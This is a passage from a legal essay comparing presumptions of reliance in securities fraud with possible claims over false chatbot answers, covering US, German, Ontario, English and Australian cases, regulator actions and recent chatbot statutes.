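The majority in *Basic* gave two reasons for presuming reliance. If every shareholder had to prove it, individual questions would overwhelm the shared ones and make the class action impossible. And people who trade at a market price probably do trust it. The vote on this part of the decision was four to two, with three justices not taking part. Justice White, dissenting, objected that many investors buy because they think the price is wrong, and that judges with no staff economists should leave such a change to Congress. But he welcomed the majority's decision to let defendants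 rebut the presumption, because otherwise the rule would come close to insuring investors against losses.

In *Halliburton*, an oil services company asked the Court to overrule the presumption, citing research that prices often absorb news slowly or irrationally. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the presumption requires only that public information generally affects prices, which the company accepted. Even an investor who looks for underpriced shares, he wrote, expects the market to correct the price eventually, and a lie can distort that investor's estimate of how far the price will move. "Reliance" in this fairly thin sense means little more than expecting prices to respond to news.

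### How a company rebuts the presumption

A company can rebut the presumption of reliance by showing that the falsehood did not affect the price. In *Basic*, the Court gave the example of professional traders who already knew about the merger talks, so that the denials could not have moved the price. The company can also show that a particular investor did not rely on the price, such as a shareholder who knew the denials were false but sold anyway to get out of a certain industry. Evidence about one investor's decision removes only that claimant, while evidence that the falsehood never affected the price can defeat the whole class.

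After *Halliburton*, when investors ask the court to certify a class, well before trial, a company can present evidence that the alleged misstatement did not affect the share price. In *Judgment Day for Fraud-on-the-Market*, Georgetown law professor Donald Langevoort finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, which does not require investors to prove an effect on the price at that stage. He reads it as a pragmatic compromise to keep as many justices as possible behind the presumption. The timing matters because companies usually settle once a court certifies a class. Langevoort reports that securities class actions produced more than $70 billion in settlements over about 15 years, and more than $14 billion in fees for the investors' lawyers.

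Companies gained another argument in Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System. Pension funds sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first", which they said had kept the share price too high until news of conflicts of interest brought it down. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) held that the generic nature of a statement is often important evidence that it did not affect the price. Investors usually infer the earlier inflation from the later fall, and that inference is weaker when the statement was vague and the bad news was specific. The Court also held that the company must persuade the judge that the price was unaffected, not merely produce some evidence. It expected this burden to matter rarely, since both sides hire experts and the evidence is seldom evenly balanced. In 2023 the appeals court decided that Goldman Sachs had met its burden and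 decertified the class.

### Buying at a false price and losing money

Suppose an investor buys a share for $50. Without a false announcement, it would have cost $45, so the price is inflated by $5. Assume the inflation stays at $5 until the truth comes out and then disappears.

| What happens next | Sale price | Investor's result | Part due to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells before the truth, nothing else changes | $50 | No loss | $0 |
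| Sells before the truth, after a recession lowers the price by $8 | $42 | Loses $8 | $0 |
| Sells after the truth, nothing else changes | $45 | Loses $5 | $5 |
| Sells after the truth and the same recession | $37 | Loses $13 | $5 |
| Sells after the truth, after a boom raises the price by $10 | $55 | Gains $5 | Disputed |

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of causation here. Transaction causation means that the falsehood led to the purchase. The presumption establishes it in all five rows of the table, because the investor bought at a price inflated by the lie. Loss causation means that the falsehood caused the investor to lose money, and it exists only if the investor still holds the share when the inflation disappears. An investor who sells for $50 before the truth comes out cannot show loss causation, because the overpayment has passed to the next buyer.

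The Supreme Court insisted on this separation in Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo (2005). Investors alleged that Dura had exaggerated the prospects of its asthma drug and inhaler. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* (2005), the shares fell 47% the day after Dura forecast disappointing revenue in February 1998. The regulator's refusal to approve the inhaler became public nine months later, and the investors did not connect any price fall to it. They argued that paying an inflated price was enough of a loss, but the Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Breyer wrote, as The New York Times reported, that a lower price could just as well reflect changed economic circumstances or new facts about the company or its industry.

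Merritt Fox, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the Court should have abandoned the two concepts for market cases. Fox (2005) explains in *Understanding Dura* that the buyer would often have bought the share anyway, since the lie made it look more attractive but also made it more expensive. He sees the overpayment as the injury and thinks the law need only exclude buyers who resold while the price was still inflated. He also notes that the decision left open what happens to the investor in the last line of the table, who would have gained $10 instead of $5 without the lie. He opposes a blanket rule against such claims. That seems right, because an investor who overpaid is still worse off even if the market rises.

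### If everyone paid the wrong price, why ask about reliance?

In *The Trouble with Basic* (2013), Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises the presumption for preserving a reliance requirement that no longer has a purpose. Traditional fraud law protects a person's decision, so courts have to determine whether the lie influenced that decision. In a claim based on a distorted price, the injury is instead that all the buyers paid too much, whatever their reasons for buying. Fisch therefore proposes dropping the reliance requirement and deciding later in the case how far the lie moved the price.

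Fisch also faults the lower courts for focusing so heavily on market efficiency. They count analysts and measure trading volume to assess it, although a lie can distort the price in an inefficient market and leave it unchanged in an efficient one. She concedes that her approach has drawbacks. It gives up protecting an investor's freedom to make decisions based on accurate information, and it gives investors less reason to read what companies publish, although accurate prices depend on some of them doing so. It also leaves an awkward case in which a lie moves the price closer to the company's true value.

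Her criticism of the theory is persuasive, but courts have moved the other way. They have kept reliance and made certification harder, including for the investors in FirstEnergy and Goldman Sachs. Her argument also doesn't support removing reliance from cases that don't involve a market, because it depends on a distorted price to connect the lie to each buyer's loss. A chatbot user who cannot show reliance usually has no comparable way to connect the misleading output to the loss.

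### Ontario, England and Australia

Ontario adopted something close to Fisch's proposal in 2005. Under Part XXIII.1 of its Securities Act, anyone who traded a company's shares between a public misrepresentation and its correction can sue, whether or not they relied on it. A company generally pays no more than 5% of its market value or C$1 million, whichever is greater. For example, if a company worth C$400 million inflated its share price by C$2, and buyers still held 25 million shares bought at the inflated price when the truth came out, they would have lost C$50 million but could collect at most C$20 million. Investors also need a judge's permission to sue, which requires a reasonable possibility of success at trial. The company has the burden of proof on loss causation and can deduct any part of the price change that it proves was unrelated to the misrepresentation. The buyer in the table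 who lost $13 would therefore start with a larger claim, which the company could reduce by proving the effect of the recession.

In England, investors suing over most of what a listed company publishes must show that they reasonably relied on it. In Allianz Global Investors v Barclays (2024), institutional investors sued over the bank's statements about its private share-trading venue. Some were index funds, which buy whatever shares make up an index without needing to read what the companies publish. The High Court struck out the claims of investors who had not read or considered the bank's published information, and refused to accept trust in the market price as a substitute. In a 2025 case against Standard Chartered, another High Court judge declined to strike out similar claims because the law was still developing and better settled at trial. English law is less strict about a prospectus,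 the document a company issues when it offers new shares. Buyers can claim for losses that an untrue prospectus caused even if they did not read it.

Australian judges have accepted market-based causation, which lets shareholders show that a company's misconduct inflated the share price without proving that they read anything, though it has not won them much money. In the first such case to reach judgment after a trial, TPT Patrol v Myer (2019), the chief executive of Myer, a department store chain, had told the market that profits would rise, and they fell. The judge accepted the theory but found that analysts had never believed the forecast and had already expected lower profits, so the share price was not inflated. In 2025 an appeals court found that the Commonwealth Bank had failed to disclose information it should have, but rejected the shareholders' claims because they had not proved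 a loss.

| System | Can an investor who never saw the statement recover? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Proof of intent or recklessness, and of loss causation |
| Ontario | Yes | A cap on damages and a judge's permission |
| England, ordinary company reports | Doubtful | Reasonable reliance, and a manager's knowledge or recklessness |
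| Australia | Yes, in principle | Proof that the price was really inflated |

### Why a private chat is different

A wrong answer in a private chat can meet two of the four conditions in the American list, because it can be material and the user can act on it before learning the truth. But it is not public, and there is no efficient market. In securities cases, the presumption depends mainly on the market, because the lie affects the price paid even by people who never saw it and costs every buyer the same $5 per share.

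Without a price, a presumption can greatly overstate the harm. In the earlier airline example, only 2,000 of the 100,000 people who read the wrong refund rule relied on it, losing $600,000 in all. If a court presumed that every reader relied and lost $300, the airline would owe $30 million. If the law limited the presumption to readers who booked a flight, and 8,000 did, the airline would owe $2.4 million, still four times the real loss. The airline could in theory rebut the presumption for the other 6,000 by questioning each one, but the presumption was meant to avoid that expense. A company accused of securities fraud can rebut the presumption for the whole class with one study of its share price.

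Loss causation is simpler for chatbot users than for investors. A passenger usually can't resell a plane ticket to someone who believes the same false rule, so the misled passenger normally bears the overpayment. The reason for the *Dura* rule therefore mostly doesn't apply, although the claimant still has to separate losses caused by the falsehood from losses with other causes.

### One answer shown to everyone

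Among AI outputs, a summary at the top of a search page is most like a public announcement. Many people who look up the same company may see roughly the same text, so a court can decide in one trial whether it was false and material. But publication shows only that people could have read the text. The trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a wrong answer changes many people's conclusions and leaves many others' unchanged, whereas an inflated share price affects everyone who buys at that price.

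A shared effect is easier to prove when the claimant is the business that the summary describes. Suppose a roofing contractor normally signs contracts with 50 of the 200 people who ask for a quote each month. While a summary falsely reports that the contractor is under investigation, the number falls to 36, and it returns to 50 after a correction. Competitors' sales do not change. The contractor has lost about 14 contracts a month, or $84,000 at a profit of $6,000 each, and this loss can be estimated without identifying which customers believed the summary.

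This resembles an event study, the usual way to measure a lie's effect on a share price, in which an expert compares a company's shares with the rest of the market around the day of an announcement. It would suit Wolf River Electric, which can name only a few of the customers it says it lost. But a small company's sales vary a good deal from month to month for no clear reason, and Google would hold the best evidence, which is when and how often it displayed the summary. If the company shows that an unexplained fall in sales began when the summary appeared and ended when it disappeared, a court could presume that the summary caused the fall and leave Google to prove another cause.

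If the readers had lost money instead, the same figures would not help them, because a court would know that 14 people a month had changed their minds but not which 14.

### A price that reflects a false claim

Automated systems have already moved share prices with false news. On 8 September 2008, Google's news service picked up a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company and treated it as new. An investment newsletter then passed the story to users of Bloomberg terminals. The shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes and recovered to about $11 by the end of the day. Anyone who sold at $3 lost about $9 a share, whether or not they had seen the article.

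If an AI system caused a similar crash today by inventing a bankruptcy, reliance would be the easiest element to prove in a Rule 10b-5 claim against its developer. The statement would be public and material, the market would be efficient, and the sellers would have traded before the correction. But the claim would probably fail because the developer would not have intended to deceive anyone and might not count as the maker of the statement. A negligence claim would not require intent, but the sellers would face the courts' long-standing fear of unlimited liability to strangers. So a presumption of reliance would add little unless the legislature also changed the rules on fault or on who may sue.

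Falsehoods can also distort the prices of ordinary goods. If popular chatbots wrongly describe one model of used car as prone to engine fires, dealers may offer $800 less for it, and every owner who sells loses money, including those who have never used a chatbot. But used cars differ in mileage and condition, sellers bargain, and no exchange publishes a single price. For reasons like these, American courts have generally refused to extend the price presumption from shares to ordinary goods, although consumer class actions have presumptions of their own. Their refusal seems a sound default, but where auction records are good enough to measure the $800 loss, an owner's case looks much like a shareholder's, and Fisch's point that market efficiency is the wrong test applies more strongly.

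### An assistant that steers purchases

A shop or marketplace whose assistant recommends products can often measure how much a false answer changed sales. Suppose an assistant tells 300,000 shoppers that a heater has a safety certificate it lacks, and 30,000 of them (10%) buy it. Among shoppers who asked before the error appeared, 4% bought it. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 300,000 would have bought the heater without the false answer, so the answer caused about 18,000 of the 30,000 purchases.

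A presumption that every buyer relied on the answer would be right for 60% of them, which meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If 6% had been buying before the error, the error would have caused only 12,000 of the 30,000 purchases, and the presumption would be wrong more often than right. Even at 60%, the presumption would make the shop overpay. If each heater cost $400 and was worthless, the buyers who relied on the answer lost $7.2 million, but refunding every buyer in full would cost $12 million. Paying each buyer 60% of the price would make the total correct but undercompensate the people who were misled.

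The case for a presumption is strongest when the user lets the assistant choose and buy the product. A woman who tells an assistant to find and order a safe heater for under $400 may never read the false statement that led to its choice. Under a strict reading of the traditional rule, she did not rely on that statement, although she depended on the assistant completely. In *Basic*, the Court quoted a description of the market as the "unpaid agent of the investor", processing information for the investor. That description fits a purchasing assistant much more literally than it fits a market. A court could reasonably presume that she relied on whatever the assistant used to make the choice, unless the company shows that she had already picked the heater herself.

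The presumption for omissions could apply to some assistants. If a shop's assistant recommends whichever product pays the shop the highest commission, and the shop chooses not to disclose this, its silence resembles that of Gale and Haslem, who also profited from the people they were helping. Accidental omissions, such as the missing rabies certificate, are harder to fit into the rule, because a general chatbot's developer may not have a duty to give complete answers. If the law presumed reliance on every material omission, users could search any long answer for something to sue over.

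### What a presumption for AI would need

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that included a presumption of causation. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced an AI system's output, a court could presume that the fault caused the output. The Commission argued that victims cannot see inside such systems and would find it very hard to trace an error to a particular failure. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The preamble also excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The Commission reasoned that the harm in those cases could be traced to a human act, so causation was no harder to prove than in cases without AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement.

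The reasoning about advice is fair for someone like Moffatt, who had one conversation, a screenshot and two tickets. It doesn't account for the 2,000 passengers who received the same wrong answer and would each have to prove reliance. Product liability law is more generous to claimants on a related point. Under the heeding presumption, courts in many American states presume that an injured person would have followed an adequate warning.

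A presumption for misled users could borrow most of its conditions from the securities cases. Claimants would have to show that the company gave many people substantially the same false answer, that the answer was material, that they received it and acted before a correction, and that behaviour changed measurably while the answer was in circulation. The last condition would replace the securities requirement of an efficient market. It would exclude most errors by general chatbots, because a user who asks about a campus or a tax rule usually acts somewhere the developer can't observe, but it would cover many errors by airlines, shops and phone companies, which have records of both the conversation and the purchase.

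The company could rebut the presumption for everyone by showing that sales or cancellations did not change, or for one person by showing that she knew the truth. The burden of persuasion would probably matter more here than the Court expected in *Goldman Sachs*. Chat evidence is often thin, so a judge would more often find it evenly balanced, and the side with the burden would then lose. Placing the burden on the company makes sense because it has the logs and can run experiments that users can't.

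A large class would still put heavy pressure on the company to settle even a weak case, which is the main complaint about securities class actions. A cap on damages like Ontario's is a reasonable answer, especially when the company was careless but did not lie, though 5% of a leading AI developer's market value would be too high to limit damages in practice. A cap set at a multiple of the service's revenue would work better for an airline or a shop, but it would leave users of a free chatbot with almost nothing. The legislature would also have to decide whether to presume reliance when a company has deleted the conversations. Doing so in every such case would encourage companies to keep good records, but it would also penalise services that delete chats to protect their users' privacy.

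## Allowing claims without reliance

Under a presumption of reliance, a company can still avoid liability by showing that people ignored its statement. Many consumer protection laws remove that defence. Under these laws, a court asks only whether a statement was likely to mislead an ordinary customer about something that matters, so it can stop a falsehood even if no misled customer comes forward.

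### The clinic in Hamm

Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, two German doctors with a reality show, run Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. Its answers to two more questions used the titles "specialist in aesthetic medicine" and "specialist in aesthetic treatments", which do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

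A week later Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer association, demanded €260 for its costs and a signed promise to pay a penalty if the statements appeared again. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and altered it so it could no longer use the German word for a medical specialist. It admitted the error but refused to sign or pay. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

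German unfair competition law bans misleading commercial conduct that could lead a consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. In a case about doctors described as "specialists", the judges reasoned that a reasonably attentive person considering a cosmetic procedure would take the word to mean a doctor who has finished recognised training and passed an exam, which these doctors had not done. She would also care about the difference, because the media have reported on botched cosmetic surgery for years. The judges needed no patient to testify to this, because they are consumers themselves and relied on their own understanding of the words.

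Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court compared the chatbot to software that drafts contracts. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated what such software does as the conduct of the company offering it. The quick repair also showed how much control Aesthetify had. The company then argued that users know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles. The judges replied that there was no evidence of such general caution, that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company expecting distrust would hardly have installed a chatbot. They cited no research, but their view fits the experiment in which few people opened the sources beside an answer.

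Aesthetify also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles. That would be a reasonable defence to a negligence claim, but an order to stop does not require fault. The court added that the company would have lost on the question of care too, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and the problem was easy to fix. It did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. It called the questions in this case neutral, although the second one, "Which specialist title do the two have?", was slightly leading because it assumed they had one.

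Repairing the chatbot did not end the case, because German courts presume that a violation will recur and normally accept only a promise backed by a penalty as proof that it won't. Each further violation can now cost Aesthetify up to €250,000. The association received only its €260 plus interest. Since 2022 the same statute has also let consumers claim damages, but they must show that the company was at fault and that the misleading conduct led them to a decision that cost them money. The second requirement amounts to reliance, which the injunction does not require.

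The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final, and DLA Piper described the case as on appeal. The likely-to-mislead test is in the statute, so the appeal matters mostly for whether a chatbot's answers count as the operator's own conduct.

### American regulators

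Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to find anyone who believed it. But private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC's remedies are modest.

Workado, for example, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Benesch, a law firm, the FTC put the true figure at 53%, about as good as a coin toss. The company had tuned the tool only on academic writing, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. In 2025 an FTC order required Workado to stop advertising the figure and notify its customers. The FTC could not fine the company because Section 5 does not provide for fines for a first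 violation. Refunds have also been harder to get since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital v. FTC that the agency could not use its usual route to court to recover customers' money.

Even a large judgment may yield little money. The FTC accused Air AI, a start-up, of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. CFO Dive reported that the 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

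Both cases concern what a company said about its AI. The FTC has been less consistent about false text that an AI system writes. It obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but later reopened the case and set the order aside. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency concluded that its complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. A rule that depends entirely on a regulator can therefore change with the government, even if the statute stays the same.

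State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have been more active against chatbots. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in June, challenges company advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price tamales and manage people's health care without disclosing that it can be wrong. On this theory, Florida does not need to trace a particular false answer to a particular loss, because the misleading statement is the advertisement. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reported that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and an injunction.

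OpenAI can answer that a warning appears beside the text box, and that showing a product being useful does not promise that it is always right. The first answer is weaker, because American deception law generally does not let a company cure a misleading advertisement with a correction that the customer sees later. The complaint's main figure, that chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events, also needs care. It comes from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that counted any significant problem, including poor sourcing. The study found major inaccuracies in about 20% of answers.

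In October eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI pointed to its built-in protections for children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In November California sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

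Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies is closer to the Hamm case, because it concerns a chatbot's own words. On Character.AI, users create characters for others to talk to. A state investigator talked to one called Emilie, which was described as a doctor of psychiatry. The chatbot's replies included a claim to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence, with an invented number. Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April 2026, according to Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026). The state sued under its law against practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a clause of that law under which the state need not show "that any person is individually injured".

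According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that its characters are fictional, are meant for role-play and carry prominent disclaimers. That would be a strong defence to a user's claim for damages. It also has some force here, because an injunction protects nobody if everyone knew Emilie was fictional. But a false licence number given in reply to a direct question is hard to recognise as role-play. The company has since filed for bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy does not normally prevent a state from seeking an injunction, but a user with a damages claim has to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

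### Private suits under state consumer laws

Nearly every American state also lets consumers sue over deceptive practices, but states disagree about whether those consumers must prove reliance. Texas requires proof of reliance by statute. In Florida, an appeals court held in Davis v. Powertel (2000) that consumers need not prove reliance, because the test is whether the practice was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer.

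New York requires causation but not reliance. In Stutman v. Chemical Bank (2000), borrowers said their bank had led them to believe there was no charge for paying off a loan early, then charged them $275. New York's highest court held that they did not have to show they would otherwise have refused the loan, though they lost because the court found nothing deceptive. Similarly, if a phone company's chatbot tells a customer that cancelling is free and she later pays a $50 cancellation fee, she may have a claim because she lost money she was told she would not owe, even if she would have chosen the same plan anyway.

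California still requires reliance but makes it easier for a group to prove. In *Vasquez v. Superior Court* (1971), a company sold freezers and frozen food on credit through salesmen who had memorised a script. The state's Supreme Court held that if the salesmen made the same material misstatements to every buyer, a court could infer that the whole class had relied on them. The inference does not require an efficient market, as the securities presumption from *Basic* does, or testimony from any buyer about what persuaded her.

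The inference of reliance suits a chatbot that repeats a stored answer, as Air Canada's may have done. Where a language model's answers vary, a class limited to customers whose chat logs contain the same false statement would resemble the buyers in *Vasquez*.

Until 2004, California's unfair competition law let almost anyone sue on behalf of the public. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property "as a result of" the violation. In re Tobacco II (2009) was a class action by smokers against tobacco companies over decades of advertising about the health risks of cigarettes. By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court held that only the named claimants had to meet the new condition, not every member of the class. The named claimants had to have relied on the deception, but it did not have to be their only reason for smoking, and after such a long campaign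 they did not have to identify particular advertisements.

Federal judges have since applied this reasoning only to falsehoods that most of the class probably saw. In Mazza v. American Honda (2012), the Ninth Circuit overturned the certification of a class of car buyers because Honda's advertising for a braking system was too limited for a court to assume that every buyer had seen it. A class of all an airline's customers would fail the same test if a chatbot's false answer had reached only 3% of them.

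A company can in theory rebut the inference. Wyatt (2015), a defence lawyer, argues in *Beyond Halliburton* that companies seldom get the chance, because judges tend not to let defendants question individual class members after certifying a class. His example is Procter & Gamble's digestive supplement Align. The company had evidence that 33% to 60% of buyers chose Align because a doctor had recommended it, but the trial judge still certified the classes. An appeals court upheld them later in 2015. Wyatt has a point about fairness, since a presumption that nobody can contest is in effect a new rule of liability. His objection is weaker when a product does not work at all, because buyers who followed a doctor's advice have wasted their money too.

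### Claims that everyone paid too much

Some claimants avoid the question of reliance by arguing that the deception raised the price for everyone. Suppose a developer advertises its assistant as dependable on tax questions and charges $20 a month, but could have charged only $17 if customers had known its error rate. Every subscriber then overpaid by $3 a month, including those who never asked about tax.

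The court in *Davis* accepted a version of this. Powertel had sold mobile phones without disclosing that they worked only on its own network. A locked phone is worth less than an unlocked one, so every buyer could claim the difference in value, whatever she had believed.

Other courts have rejected such claims. In Small v. Lorillard Tobacco (1999), smokers sought refunds for their cigarettes because the manufacturers had hidden how addictive nicotine is. New York's highest court held that being deceived into a purchase is not itself an injury, and noted that the smokers had not alleged any effect on the price. In Oliveira v. Amoco Oil (2002), a driver did allege that false advertising had raised the price of premium petrol, but he did not claim to have seen any of the advertising. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the advertising had not deceived him.

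The Florida approach fits AI subscriptions better than the Illinois one, since a service that is less reliable than advertised is worth less to every subscriber. But the difference in value is hard to measure. Experts usually survey customers about what they would pay for different versions of a product, which does not show what the company would have charged. The approach also gives nothing to people who use a chatbot for free, and a subscriber who loses $10,000 because of a false answer would be compensated only for overpaying for the subscription.

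### Why federal courts require concrete harm

Some statutes let claimants collect a fixed sum, called statutory damages, without proving how much they lost. The total can be large when a service has millions of users, but TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) limits who can collect these damages in federal court.

TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that marked a customer as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of it. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal law that allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, including punitive damages. But TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in dispute.

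The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the false alerts. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a claimant must have suffered a concrete harm, and Congress cannot create one by authorizing damages for a violation. The Court found that the harm to the 1,853 resembled defamation, but it compared the alerts about the rest to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. A risk of future harm might justify an injunction but not damages.

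The same reasoning would apply if Congress let everyone who received a false chatbot answer sue for $100. Of the 100,000 people who read the airline's wrong refund rule, the 2,000 who overpaid could collect in federal court, but those who did nothing probably could not. A man would also have difficulty suing there if a chatbot generated a false accusation about him in a conversation that nobody else saw.

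An older decision, *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), did allow a claim without reliance. A Black woman who was testing for discrimination asked about apartments and was falsely told that none were free. She did not intend to rent and did not rely on the answer, but the Supreme Court let her sue because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information. A white tester who got a true answer could not sue. In 2024 the Court called *Havens* an unusual case that it did not want to extend, so the decision is weak support for claims by people who test chatbots.

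*TransUnion* does not bind state courts, many of which hear claims that federal courts must refuse. Justice Thomas noted in dissent that this may leave defendants worse off, because a company that moves a class action to federal court and then shows that the class suffered no harm may have the case sent back to state court. The decision also does not restrict regulators. The majority reasoned in part that officials who answer to the public, not private claimants, should choose which violations to pursue.

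### Private claims in the new chatbot laws

Most of the recent chatbot statutes leave enforcement to the state. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois, for instance, lets a state department fine violators up to $10,000. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence, and leaves enforcement to the professional boards.

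Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no new claim. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still dispute causation and blame the claimant. A few other measures do give individuals a claim.

| Measure | What the operator must not do | Reliance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Let a companion chatbot pass for a human without a clear notice, among other duties | Not mentioned | An injury resulting from the violation, then actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
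| New York S7263-A, not passed | Let a chatbot give advice that only a licensed professional may give | Not mentioned | Actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful |
| New York A222, introduced in 2025 | Give materially misleading or incorrect information through a chatbot that replaces a human representative | Not mentioned | Financial loss or other demonstrable harm resulting from the information |

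None of the three compensates a person who lost nothing, and only SB 243 sets a minimum sum. Omitting the word "reliance" changes less than it seems to, because a wrong answer about a refund can hardly cause a loss unless somebody acts on it. The omission does remove the requirement that trusting the answer was reasonable. Under A222, Moffatt would not have had to explain why they did not click on the link. The bill also protects operators that correct the information and remedy the harm within 30 days of a complaint, which rewards quick fixes but gives companies little reason to look for errors before somebody complains.

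The New York Senate bill, S7263-A, has drawn the most criticism. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill commits a crime, and that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot does the same. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that the bill goes much further, covering any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal from an unlicensed person, even if the chatbot never claims to be licensed.

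The objection is sound. As drafted, the bill could cover an accurate answer about a lease but would not cover the invented campus in Hangzhou, so it is not really about falsehood. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* adds that a notice that the chatbot is not human is no defence, and that companies that only license the technology to others are not liable. The clinic would therefore be liable, but the model's developer would not. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and will lapse with the legislative session at the end of the year unless it passes.

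Some claimants are suing under existing law. In a suit covered by CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment.

### Early correction and its price

The best argument for dropping reliance is speed. In the Hamm case, a letter arrived about a week after the chatbot gave false answers, and Aesthetify disabled the chatbot immediately. The association's only evidence was a record of three questions and answers. A reliance rule would have meant waiting until a patient had chosen the clinic because of the false title, suffered a loss, which may be a botched operation, and sued.

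A correction can also remove true information. Aesthetify's filter blocks the word "specialist", although some of its current or former employees hold specialist titles, so a patient asking about them may get no useful answer. This is tolerable on a clinic's website, where staff can list the qualifications. For a general chatbot, a long series of orders against particular sentences could remove much accurate medical or legal information along with the errors.

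The main danger is that people will sue for money when nobody has been harmed. This happened in California before 2004, when claimants did not need to have lost anything. One law firm sued well over a thousand small businesses, mostly car repair shops and restaurants, over minor violations and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. The scandal helped persuade voters to require that claimants have lost money or property.

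Chatbots would make such a business easier. If a model gives a false answer to one question in 1,000, a lawyer can use software to ask it 10,000 questions overnight and expect to find about ten violations, without finding any customer who was misled. If the law awarded even a small payment for each violation, it would reward people for finding errors whether or not real users ever saw them.

Germany limits this by restricting who may sue and what they can collect. To sue, a consumer association must be on an official list, which generally requires at least 75 individual members or three member associations. In a case like Hamm, it can recover its costs but not damages. A legislature could reasonably combine that approach with a requirement that the tester ask what a normal customer would ask. This would allow a claim based on the three questions to the clinic's chatbot, but not one based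 on searching through 10,000 unusual prompts for one bad answer.

Injunctions do not compensate people who have already lost money. New York's A222 bill would compensate users who prove a loss, without requiring them to prove that trusting the chatbot was reasonable. This is a better model for compensation than paying a fixed sum to everyone who read the answer, provided that courts can still reduce the award of a user who ignored a specific warning. Claimants would still have to prove that the answer alone caused the loss.

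## Product liability and the link between defect and injury

If a false answer leads to physical injury, the injured person can also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by defects in its products, generally without proof of carelessness. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Product liability generally does not cover pure economic loss, so the family that wasted 6,000 yuan on a room near the invented campus could not use it.

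The usual definition of a defect does not depend on what anyone believed. A faulty brake can injure a driver who has never thought about brakes. But a false statement causes harm only if someone acts on it or, as in several of the health cases, stays at home because of it. The claimant therefore has to prove reliance as part of causation. The exception is an AI agent that acts by itself, for example by switching off a heating system in winter.

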